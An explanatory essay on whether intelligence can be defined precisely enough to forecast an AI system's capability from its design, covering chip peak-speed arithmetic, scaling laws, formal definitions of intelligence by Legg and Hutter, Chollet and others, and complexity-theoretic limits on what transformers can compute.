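# Whether intelligence can be defined well enough to forecast an AI system's capability from its architecture

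## What it would mean to forecast capability from a design

A capability forecast is a prediction, made before an artificial intelligence (AI) system is built, of what it will be able to do. Developers need such forecasts because creating a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. Lawmakers need them because their rules will apply to systems that do not yet exist. In many branches of engineering, people can make forecasts from a design. A structural engineer, for example, can calculate what load a bridge will bear before construction begins. AI researchers, however, have no agreed definition of intelligence, and so no agreed quantity to forecast. They also have no accepted method for working out a system's abilities from its design.

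### Peak speed from a drawing

Computer chips show what a forecast from a design looks like when it works. A chip holds a certain number of arithmetic units, each unit completes a certain number of operations per tick of the chip's clock, and the clock ticks at a known rate. The product of those numbers is the chip's peak speed. Take the A100, a graphics processor that many companies have used to train neural networks. Its maker, NVIDIA (2020), gives it 108 multiprocessors with 4 tensor cores each, a tensor core being a unit that multiplies small grids of numbers. Each tensor core does 256 multiply-adds per tick, and a multiply-add counts as two operations. At 1.41 billion ticks per second, this makes

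108 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second.

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists the same peak for 16-bit arithmetic. An engineer could have calculated it from the design before the factory made any chips.

The arithmetic also works for a supercomputer. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has headed the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, since June 2026. It has 13,789,440 cores (TOP500, 2026), each of which can do 128 high-precision operations per clock tick, at 1.55 billion ticks per second. Multiplying these numbers gives 2.736 exaflop/s, or 2.736 billion billion operations per second. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the same theoretical peak, to the last digit.

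Peak speed is an upper limit, and how close a machine comes to it depends on the job. On Linpack, a benchmark that solves one enormous system of linear equations, LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 percent of its peak. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to the data-heavy work of real scientific programs, it reached 0.022 exaflop/s, less than 1 percent. Machines with nearly equal peaks can also perform differently on the same job. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists a peak of 2.74 exaflop/s for El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, which is practically the same as LineShine's. El Capitan reached only 1.809 exaflop/s on Linpack.

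For a specified job, calculation can account for some of the gap between a chip's peak speed and its actual speed, giving a performance forecast without running the job. In its guide, NVIDIA compares the time a chip spends on arithmetic with the time it spends fetching data from memory. If the two overlap, the longer one determines how long the job takes. NVIDIA's older V100 chip can do 125 trillion operations per second and read about 900 billion bytes per second from its main memory, so a job must perform about 139 operations per byte to use the chip's full arithmetic speed. One typical neural-network layer performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 inputs at once, so arithmetic limits its speed. With a single input, the same layer performs about 1 operation per byte, so memory limits it to roughly 0.9 trillion operations per second, under 1 percent of the peak. NVIDIA calls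 this method a first-order approximation and recommends measurement where accuracy matters.

An *ex ante* model of AI would predict a system's capability from its specification before anyone had trained a system of that kind.

### What goes into a neural network

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, multiplying and adding at every connection. Its behaviour comes from training, which starts with random connection strengths and adjusts them until the outputs improve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) characterises such a system by four ingredients. The architecture is the set of layers, their widths and how they connect. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that are relevant to one another. The data are the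 examples the network trains on. The task, or objective, is a formula that scores how badly the network is doing on those examples. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the connection strengths, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the score. It includes the random starting values and settings such as step size. These four ingredients and the amount of training make up the full recipe.

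The design of the A100 chip fixes its peak speed, regardless of how the chip has been used. A network's architecture does not fix its abilities in the same way, because they depend largely on the strengths of its connections, which are set during training. An untrained network produces only noise. If one copy is trained on records of chess games and another on French novels, the first will play chess and the second will write French, even though their architectures are identical.

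The connection strengths are called parameters, or weights. The architecture determines how many there are, and training sets their values. Kimi K3, a language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Kimi K3 can take in a million at a time.

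Training loss is the network's average error at its training task. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which it does by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5. Researchers usually also measure loss on new text of the same kind, to check that the model hasn't just memorized its training examples.

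Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one of its thresholds at 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute. A single A100 chip running at peak speed would take about a thousand years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them would take 37 days at peak speed, and longer in practice because real jobs run slower.

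Loss measures how well a system predicts text, but users care about what it can do for them. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes benchmarks as proxies, since nobody can test a system on every input it might meet. As an example of how a proxy can mislead, Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Different tests can also rank the same model differently. Kimi K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, but an independent British test put its cybersecurity skills far behind theirs, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

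Capability here means what a finished system can do on stated tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter a lot. "Reasoning" models solve harder problems when they can use more computation on intermediate steps, and a model with a web browser and a memory can finish tasks that the same model cannot finish without them.

Developers first train a language model to predict tokens (pre-training), then train it again to make it more useful (post-training). In the second stage, they may fine-tune it on selected examples or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs such as a mathematical answer that a program can check. Two systems with the same architecture and pre-training can therefore end up with quite different abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the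 time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and longer initial training. A forecast based on architecture alone would miss the effects of post-training and this extra computation.

### Four kinds of forecast

In one sense, a function from recipe to capability already exists, because a researcher can carry out the recipe and test the result. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the process is hidden, since a researcher can write down every ingredient and record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty to complexity. But carrying out the recipe takes as much work as building the system, so a forecast has to be a shortcut, like the peak-speed formula. Different shortcuts require the forecaster to know different things.

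A forecast from architecture alone could identify a limit that holds under any training. For example, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that three of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 keep a fixed-size memory of earlier text. A network with only such layers could not repeat arbitrarily long random text, whatever its training, because the text would eventually exceed the memory's capacity. A forecast could also rank two architectures, if one beat the other under every reasonable choice of data and learning rule. It could not predict a benchmark score, because the same architecture scores differently after different training.

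With the full recipe but no training results, a forecaster could try to correctly predict a system's loss or benchmark score before anyone had trained a system of that kind. This is the nearest counterpart to the chip calculation. The hardest input to supply is a usable description of the data. Simon and colleagues observe that nobody has yet found a simple way to characterise it. They know of no framework that uses data and architecture to reliably predict even how fast loss falls as models grow.

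In practice, large developers forecast from trial runs. They train a series of small models by the same recipe, fit a curve to the results (a "scaling law") and extend it to the size they plan to build. Nguyen counts these curves among the field's few far-reaching predictive tools, because they hold across many orders of magnitude and let researchers estimate the final loss before they pay for the large run. The forecast succeeds if the large model's result falls within a margin stated beforehand, but that success is little evidence about whether anyone could have made the forecast without the small models. The curves hold within a family of architectures, so a developer who changes the architecture substantially has to run new trials.

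A forecast from past systems does not use the design. The forecaster collects the scores of models released by various companies, finds a trend and extends it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continued for two years, the tasks would become roughly eleven times as complex. This method needs a long enough record and a scale that applies to very different systems. It succeeds if the next systems, whoever builds them, fall within the predicted range. It therefore suits outsiders, who often cannot find out how the most advanced models work. However, it gives no grounds for choosing between two proposed designs or for expecting a new one to break the trend.

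### Two separate gaps

Moonshot's publicity for Kimi K3 shows how easily the lack of a definition of intelligence gets mixed up with the lack of a method for forecasting it from architecture. The Decoder relayed the company's claim that the new architecture delivers "2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute". *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes the quantity as model improvement for a given amount of compute, and credits better training and data recipes as well as changes in the architecture. The claim therefore uses "intelligence" to mean some measure of improvement and counts most of the recipe as "architecture". The 2.5 figure is of very little use for predicting the next model's capability from its architecture.

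A quantity can be well defined even if nobody knows how to derive it from a design. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings determines the expected result, so a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 percent, with draws counting half. Chess programs have ratings too, but nobody can work out a program's rating from its code. Its programmers have to measure it by playing the program against opponents of known strength. Similarly, training loss can be defined in one line of mathematics, but finding its value still requires training the model or smaller ones like it.

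Supercomputers are the opposite case. LineShine's peak performance is easy to calculate, but people disagree about what "most powerful" means. LineShine leads on Linpack and HPCG, but on a third benchmark, which allows the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI work, El Capitan comes first and LineShine fourth. Dongarra expects the field to judge future machines by useful scientific throughput, a different quantity that is much harder to define.

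AI capability could also become predictable without a definition of intelligence. Suppose somebody found a formula that turned a model's full recipe into a score on each of a thousand benchmarks. We could use it to predict whether a planned model will be able to find flaws in a given body of code, but not to settle whether the model will be intelligent. Nguyen compares two verdicts on the language models of a few years ago. The researchers who examined GPT-4 thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, held that AI systems were not yet as smart as a house cat. Anyone could already test these systems. The two sides disagreed about which abilities should count, so better forecasts of the scores would not have resolved their disagreement.

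## Proposed definitions of intelligence, and whether they can be applied to a design

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Anyone with a test can apply his definition, which isn't true of most others. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter quote 71 definitions, including Boring's. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

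Most of the 71 definitions describe what a mind can do. The psychologist Hans Eysenck also included the biology behind it. He used "intelligence A" for the brain's anatomy and physiology, "intelligence B" for the way this shows in everyday behaviour, and "intelligence C" for performance on tests. Boring's definition covers only C. Forecasting an AI system's capability from its design would require working out B or C from the machine equivalent of A.

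Boring's definition also works badly for machines. An IQ score compares one person with a population whose average is 100, but the population of machines changes every year, and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add that IQ tests assume the person taking them isn't just a set of tricks for answering IQ questions. A computer program could have one routine for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, get a respectable score, and be nearly useless for anything else.

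### Performance in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter thought many of the definitions they had collected made the same point in different words. Most tied intelligence to success at some goal, and most required the ability to cope when goals and surroundings change. They summarized these ideas as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed it as a formula.

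The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. It interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent can only choose "up" or "down", and it earns a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. The rewards represent the goal, so the agent doesn't need language to learn what it is supposed to do.

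Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π (pi) as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ).

Here μ (mu) is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer can simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

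K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The total weights each environment by 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight.

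Environments must be weighted unequally, because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. IQ tests reward this preference too. The rules 2k and 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 both produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but the first continues with 10 and the second with 58, and an examiner would accept only 10.

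To illustrate how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game whose shortest program is 3 bits long and a maze whose shortest program is 6 bits long (real programs would be far longer). The guessing game has a weight of 1/8 and the maze has a weight of 1/64. Agent 1 is good at the guessing game and poor at the maze, while agent 2 is fair at the guessing game and excellent at the maze.

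| | Expected reward, guessing game | Expected reward, maze | Score if the game takes 3 bits and the maze 6 | Score if the game takes 6 bits and the maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.1025 | 0.0325 |
| Agent 2 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.0650 | 0.1263 |

With the original lengths, agent 1 scores 0.80/8 + 0.16/64 = 0.1025 and beats agent 2. Swapping the lengths, as in the last column, gives agent 2 almost four times agent 1's score, although neither agent has changed.

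A swap like this can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formula assumes that all programs run on one fixed computer, the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in command for drawing mazes, the maze program would be short. Legg and Hutter point out that changing machines can lengthen a shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one machine to the other. But because the weights are powers of two, even a 20-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

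### How much depends on the weights

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It used a close variant of the measure and studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence, as long as the same reference machine supplies the weights for both the agent and the measure.

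If the reference machines differ, AIXI can rank almost last. An environment can give zero reward forever after the first action AIXI takes, and maximum reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machines give this environment a program so short that it receives 99.9 percent of the weight. On such a machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999. This requires only a small change to the machine, because adding about ten bits to the program of every other environment cuts their weights to a thousandth.

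Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can say which machines are natural. They regard machines that give arbitrary agents high scores as unnatural, but know of no satisfactory test for naturalness. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine.

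The theorem describes the worst case, so it leaves open how much the ranking of two real systems would change between, say, two ordinary programming languages. Without the weights, though, no agent would rank above any other. Leike and Hutter show that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, because some environment always rewards the second agent and punishes the first.

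In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to using simplicity as the weight. They find the word vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Elementary particles combine into planets, and people into firms and nations, so simplicity and complexity exist side by side. They accept that simplicity can matter in choosing an algorithm for a practical reason: it affects how much computation is needed, whether or not the world is simple.

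The charge of vagueness is only half fair, since K is exact once the machine is fixed. The other charge is harder to answer. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes it concrete by noting that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Some concentration is unavoidable, because any weights with a finite total must favor a limited set of environments, but this set has very little to do with the tasks people want AI systems for. Even if a developer could calculate a planned system's universal intelligence, they would learn little about whether it could run an office or find flaws in code.

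No general method can compute K, the length of the shortest program for an environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A calculation can approach the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close it is. A practical test would run the agent in a random sample of environments. It might also replace K with a related measure that takes running time into account, as José Hernández-Orallo did for his C-Test, which uses letter sequences graded by complexity, such as "a, d, g, j" (complexity 9, next letter m) and the harder "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (complexity 12, next letter g).

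Testing an agent in this way requires having the agent, but applying the formula does not, because π can be any exact rule for choosing actions. For very simple agents, Legg and Hutter could argue from the rule to a ranking. One of their agents keeps a table of which action has been rewarded after each observation. They rank it above an agent that acts at random, and also above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which can only play chess. An agent whose table also covers the previous two cycles ranks higher still, since it can learn to alternate between "up" and "down". These rankings are, in a sense, forecasts from a design. They work because the agents are so simple that their behaviour is obvious from their descriptions, and Legg and Hutter say that such comparisons usually become difficult for more complex agents.

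A neural network's architecture does not determine π, because the same architecture chooses different actions after different training. One could instead treat the untrained network and its learning rule together as the agent, and π would then include whatever the network learned along the way. The specification would in principle determine this agent's score, but finding the score would mean simulating the training in every environment.

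### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by how well an agent performs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet treats skill as the product of intelligence, so a program that already plays chess perfectly but cannot learn anything else has almost no intelligence by this definition.

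Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and over the courses of training a system might go through. For a single task and a single course of training, the contribution is roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and the skill is the level of performance that counts as good enough. The three remaining terms again come from Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet measures them relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task at that level.

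Suppose that this program is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the relevant information the system contains before training. If the untrained system supplies 200 bits of the program, the priors are 0.2. Experience is the relevant information that training adds. If this comes to 300 bits, the experience is 0.3. Generalisation difficulty measures how far success on the training examples falls short of success at the task. If 400 bits of the program are still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples, the difficulty is 0.4. The ratio is then 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. A second system that differed only in needing 600 bits of experience would get 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5.

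The experience term penalises a system for learning slowly, but not for being given training that teaches it nothing new. Chollet compares a fast learner, which has absorbed everything useful after ten steps of training, with a slow learner, which needs a hundred. The formula counts only those steps for each learner, even if both complete the whole course.

He explains generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program is given two examples, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if greater than zero", but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly. Handling new situations can therefore take more information than fitting past examples does.

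Of the well-known definitions, Chollet's comes closest to taking a design as its input. In his definition, an intelligent system produces skilled programs. His example is the algorithm that builds and trains a neural network to play games, with the trained network as its output. The system being measured includes the architecture, the starting values and the learning rule. The training data enter through the probabilities of the various courses of training.

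Computing the score, though, requires finding shortest programs, which are uncomputable here as in universal intelligence. Someone must also choose the tasks, the values and the required levels of skill. The most important problem for forecasting is that the formula counts only training that brings the system up to the required level, so whoever applies it must already know how the training turns out, which is what a forecaster is trying to predict.

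Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and does not claim that it is the "one true" definition. He suggests that developers could build systems to maximise a computable approximation of it. He also devised a benchmark guided by this definition, now called ARC-AGI, whose puzzles are meant to be new to the system being tested.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. Legg and Hutter had already argued against judging intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. This objection applies better to computing resources than to experience, the resource Chollet counts. Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal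 intelligence, also rewards agents for learning quickly.

Learning efficiency alone is not enough to forecast what a system will be able to do, because that also depends on how much training the system gets. An inefficient learner trained on trillions of words may end up able to do far more than an efficient one trained on a small library. A lawmaker worried about what next year's systems will be able to do would want a forecast of their skills, with efficiency as at most one input.

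### Newer definitions

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who dealt with similar confusion over the word "probability". Carnap thought that a precise replacement for an everyday concept could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. It should be similar enough to the old concept, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it helps scientists state general laws. Chen applies these standards to six existing definitions, including IQ scores, reward and learning efficiency, and prefers predictive ability. Since prediction alone does not explain successful action, he defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

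Something close to the first half of Chen's definition, making predictions, can be measured in language models. Legg and Hutter describe an earlier proposal by Matt Mahoney to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with a test of how far a program can compress a large body of text. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, because a program that predicts the next character well needs few bits to record it. A language model's training loss is essentially the same quantity in different units, so this candidate is the closest to something developers already measure and forecast. Legg and Hutter cautioned that a powerful compressor might not easily turn into a general-purpose AI. Similarly, a system that predicts well might not meet Chen's second requirement, benefiting from its predictions.

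*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) treats intelligence as imitation in a broad sense, the ability to produce more examples of a concept after being given some. To measure this, a chosen set of judges, who may be people or programs, each score the original examples and the system's output. The system is "ε-intelligent" (epsilon-intelligent) for that concept if no judge's overall scores for the two sets differ by more than ε. Ng gives the example of a chatbot drawing pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. If one judge rates the real pictures 0.90 on average for authenticity and the chatbot's 0.86, the gap is 0.04. If a more discerning judge finds a gap of 0.12, ε must be at least 0.12, because the largest gap counts.

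This definition applies only to output. Ng says a system can count as intelligent even if it cannot learn or if it relies on memory, and he treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate matter. A photocopier would score perfectly under the formula as it stands, since judges could find no difference between exact copies and the originals. More seriously for a forecaster, the result depends on the judges as well as the system, so even a complete specification of the system would not be enough to predict it.

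People have long disagreed about whether a definition of intelligence should consider how a system works internally. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can carry on any conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. It would behave intelligently, but most people feel that it would have no intelligence of its own. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine does well in a huge range of environments, it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They contrast their view with that of Ricardo Gudwin, who thought that an evaluator should examine a system's architecture and algorithms as well as its behaviour.

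Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, sides with those who look inside. He defines a system's intelligence density as

log N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is of almost no help in predicting the other. A table for multiplying single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. Its density is log<sub>2</sub> 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. The schoolbook method of long multiplication needs the same table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, some 800 bits in all, but it works for numbers of any length. For two 1,000-digit numbers Choi's formula gives a density of about 8, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit in this way while its description stays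 the same size. Block's table does the opposite. A table for 100-word conversations would need about 10<sup>400</sup> entries, and its density would be practically zero.

The distinction between a system's internal workings and its behaviour has some value for forecasting. A lookup table and an algorithm may give identical answers to every question in a test, but only the algorithm will keep giving correct answers to questions outside the table's range. Someone who knew which of the two the system used could predict how it would perform beyond the test.

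Choi's formula also takes part of its input from the design. For a neural network, C is the total size of the weights, which a developer knows once she has chosen the architecture and the number of bits per weight. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would come to about 45 trillion bits at 16 bits each. But N depends on what the network learns in training, so it can't be determined from the architecture alone. The criterion for "knowing" is also too coarse to distinguish one planned model from another. In Choi's classification, language models, human brains and the ordinary method of adding numbers all meet it.

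### One capacity or many

All these formulas assume that "intelligence" refers to a single thing worth measuring, at least within some chosen set of tasks. Legg and Hutter's collection shows that psychologists never agreed on this. Arthur Jensen called intelligence a general factor in all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi called it a composite of several functions that a person needs to survive and get ahead in a particular culture.

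*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) finds the same division among AI researchers, though few of them say which side they are on. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, which systems have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of creature and its surroundings, with no common scale for comparing them. Universal intelligence is a realist measure, because adding up rewards from different environments only makes sense if the rewards are comparable. Oldenburg and her colleagues also count Chollet's benchmark as realist in spirit.

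One test case is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions. This method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks, where an animal that navigates by landmarks would do much better. Pluralists infer that there is no best way to navigate, and hence no universal standard for ranking the two. Realists reply that the ant and the human are both finding approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that people have imposed the description "path planning" on the ant, and that the ant and the human face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings.

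The octopus raises a similar difficulty, because much of its neural processing takes place in its arms. Pluralists think this shows that intelligence belongs to a whole body in its environment, and that nobody could extract an algorithm from the octopus and rank that algorithm. Realists say that a computation can be spread over eight arms and still be one computation. Each side assumes its own view of what intelligence is, so more facts about octopuses are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

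Oldenburg and her colleagues acknowledge that if, as pluralists hold, every way of coping successfully with an environment counts as intelligence, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous or efficient a system is in a given setting. Realists have difficulty choosing weights. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows how much a universal ranking can depend on the weights, and nobody has found a neutral basis for choosing them.

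A researcher can also take a position in between, believing that a single capacity exists but testing each skill separately because there is no good universal measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and her colleagues place among the pluralists, is more concerned with the tests themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also cannot explain themselves.

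When larger language models improve smoothly on many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see progress on the benchmarks developers have chosen, which may not carry over to other tasks. This disagreement affects how far a forecaster should generalize from a result. If the realists are right, a model's scores on familiar tasks are good evidence of how it will perform on tasks nobody has tried, and one number might summarize most of what it can do. If the pluralists are right, each kind of task needs its own forecast. Statistics on released models can show whether scores on different tasks tend to rise together. Even a very strong tendency would not settle what intelligence is, because a pluralist can accept the pattern and regard the common factor behind it as a convenient summary.

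## Mathematical proofs about what an architecture can compute or learn

Mathematicians can prove some things about a neural network before anyone trains it. The proofs don't require a definition of intelligence, because each one concerns a specific kind of task or measure of error. Most describe what an architecture could compute with the best possible weights. A few describe what a network will learn from a given set of data, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know.

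### Approximating any function

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Adding the outputs of several such units gives a line that bends at each threshold, and with enough bends it can closely follow any continuous curve. Ten units can follow x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025, and twenty units reduce the error to about 0.0006.

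Nguyen says results of this kind help explain how networks can learn very complex tasks. But they are little use for comparing designs, because they hold for practically all standard architectures. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not whether training can find them from a finite set of examples. A flexible enough network can fit those examples and still give any answer at all for inputs between them. Simon and colleagues consider it apparent that deep networks can represent enough functions. They are puzzled by how training picks a good function from such an enormous class, and why a method as simple as taking small steps that reduce the error succeeds.

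### What one pass through a transformer cannot do

Proofs of what a network cannot compute are more useful to a forecaster because they hold for every setting of the weights, and so for every kind of training. The transformer has such a limit, which is easiest to see in a game with cups.

A player reads a list of instructions for rearranging a row of five cups, labelled A to E, and must state their final order. Swapping the first two cups turns ABCDE into BACDE. Moving the last cup to the front then gives EBACD, and swapping the second and fifth gives EDACB. Predicting the output of a program that repeatedly swaps the values of its variables is the same kind of problem.

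A person would follow the instructions one at a time, but a team could work faster by combining consecutive pairs at the same time. Each pair becomes a single rearrangement, so 1,024 instructions reduce to 512 after one round and to one after ten. Doubling the length of the list adds one round. In a single pass, a transformer reads the input and produces one token. A longer input increases the computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

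To make precise claims about what a transformer can compute, theorists compare it with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The key class is TC<sup>0</sup>, whose circuits have a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. To prove that a single pass of a transformer fits into TC<sup>0</sup>, researchers build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and join them. The majority gates compute the averages that attention takes over the input. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit's depth is fixed too.

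The pairing method for the cups needs a depth that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which places the task in a larger class called NC<sup>1</sup>. The task is one of the hardest in NC<sup>1</sup>, because anyone with a fixed-depth circuit for it could convert that circuit into one for any other problem in the class. So if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different classes, no transformer can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass. Tracking four cups is easier, because rearrangements of four objects break down into counting by twos and threes, which majority gates can do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, if the two classes differ, an idealised transformer can solve exactly those tracking problems that break down in this way.

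Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, though theorists believe it is much smaller. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the year's most important result in the field so far but sees no technique in it for separating the traditional classes.

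The TC<sup>0</sup> proof allows the network a few more bits per number as the input gets longer. If the number of bits stays fixed, the limit is stricter and needs no unproved assumption. With fixed bits, a single pass cannot track even two cups through swap lists of every length, because it cannot tell whether a long list has an odd or even number of swaps. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider this version less informative, partly because such a network cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input.

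Both versions concern lists of unlimited length, so neither gives the length at which a particular network will start to fail. In principle, one transformer layer can do one round of pairing. Twenty layers would then be enough for about a million instructions, and Kimi K3 can read only about a million tokens at once. No one could use the theorem alone to name a list that fits into a real model's input and on which the model must fail.

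Training may not find such a solution even if it exists. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* compares transformers with networks that use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a fixed-size memory after each token. One version of Gated DeltaNet can, in theory, track five cups through a list of any length. The researchers trained both kinds of network on tracking tasks of increasing difficulty and tested them on sequences of up to about 64,000 changes. The recurrent networks handled all but the hardest level at every length, and generalised only to a limited extent on the hardest. The transformers could not learn the hardest level even at the lengths used in training. They also failed on longer sequences at the easiest level, where each variable keeps its first value forever, although in theory they can succeed. The two designs ranked as the theory implied, but both performed below their theoretical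 limits.

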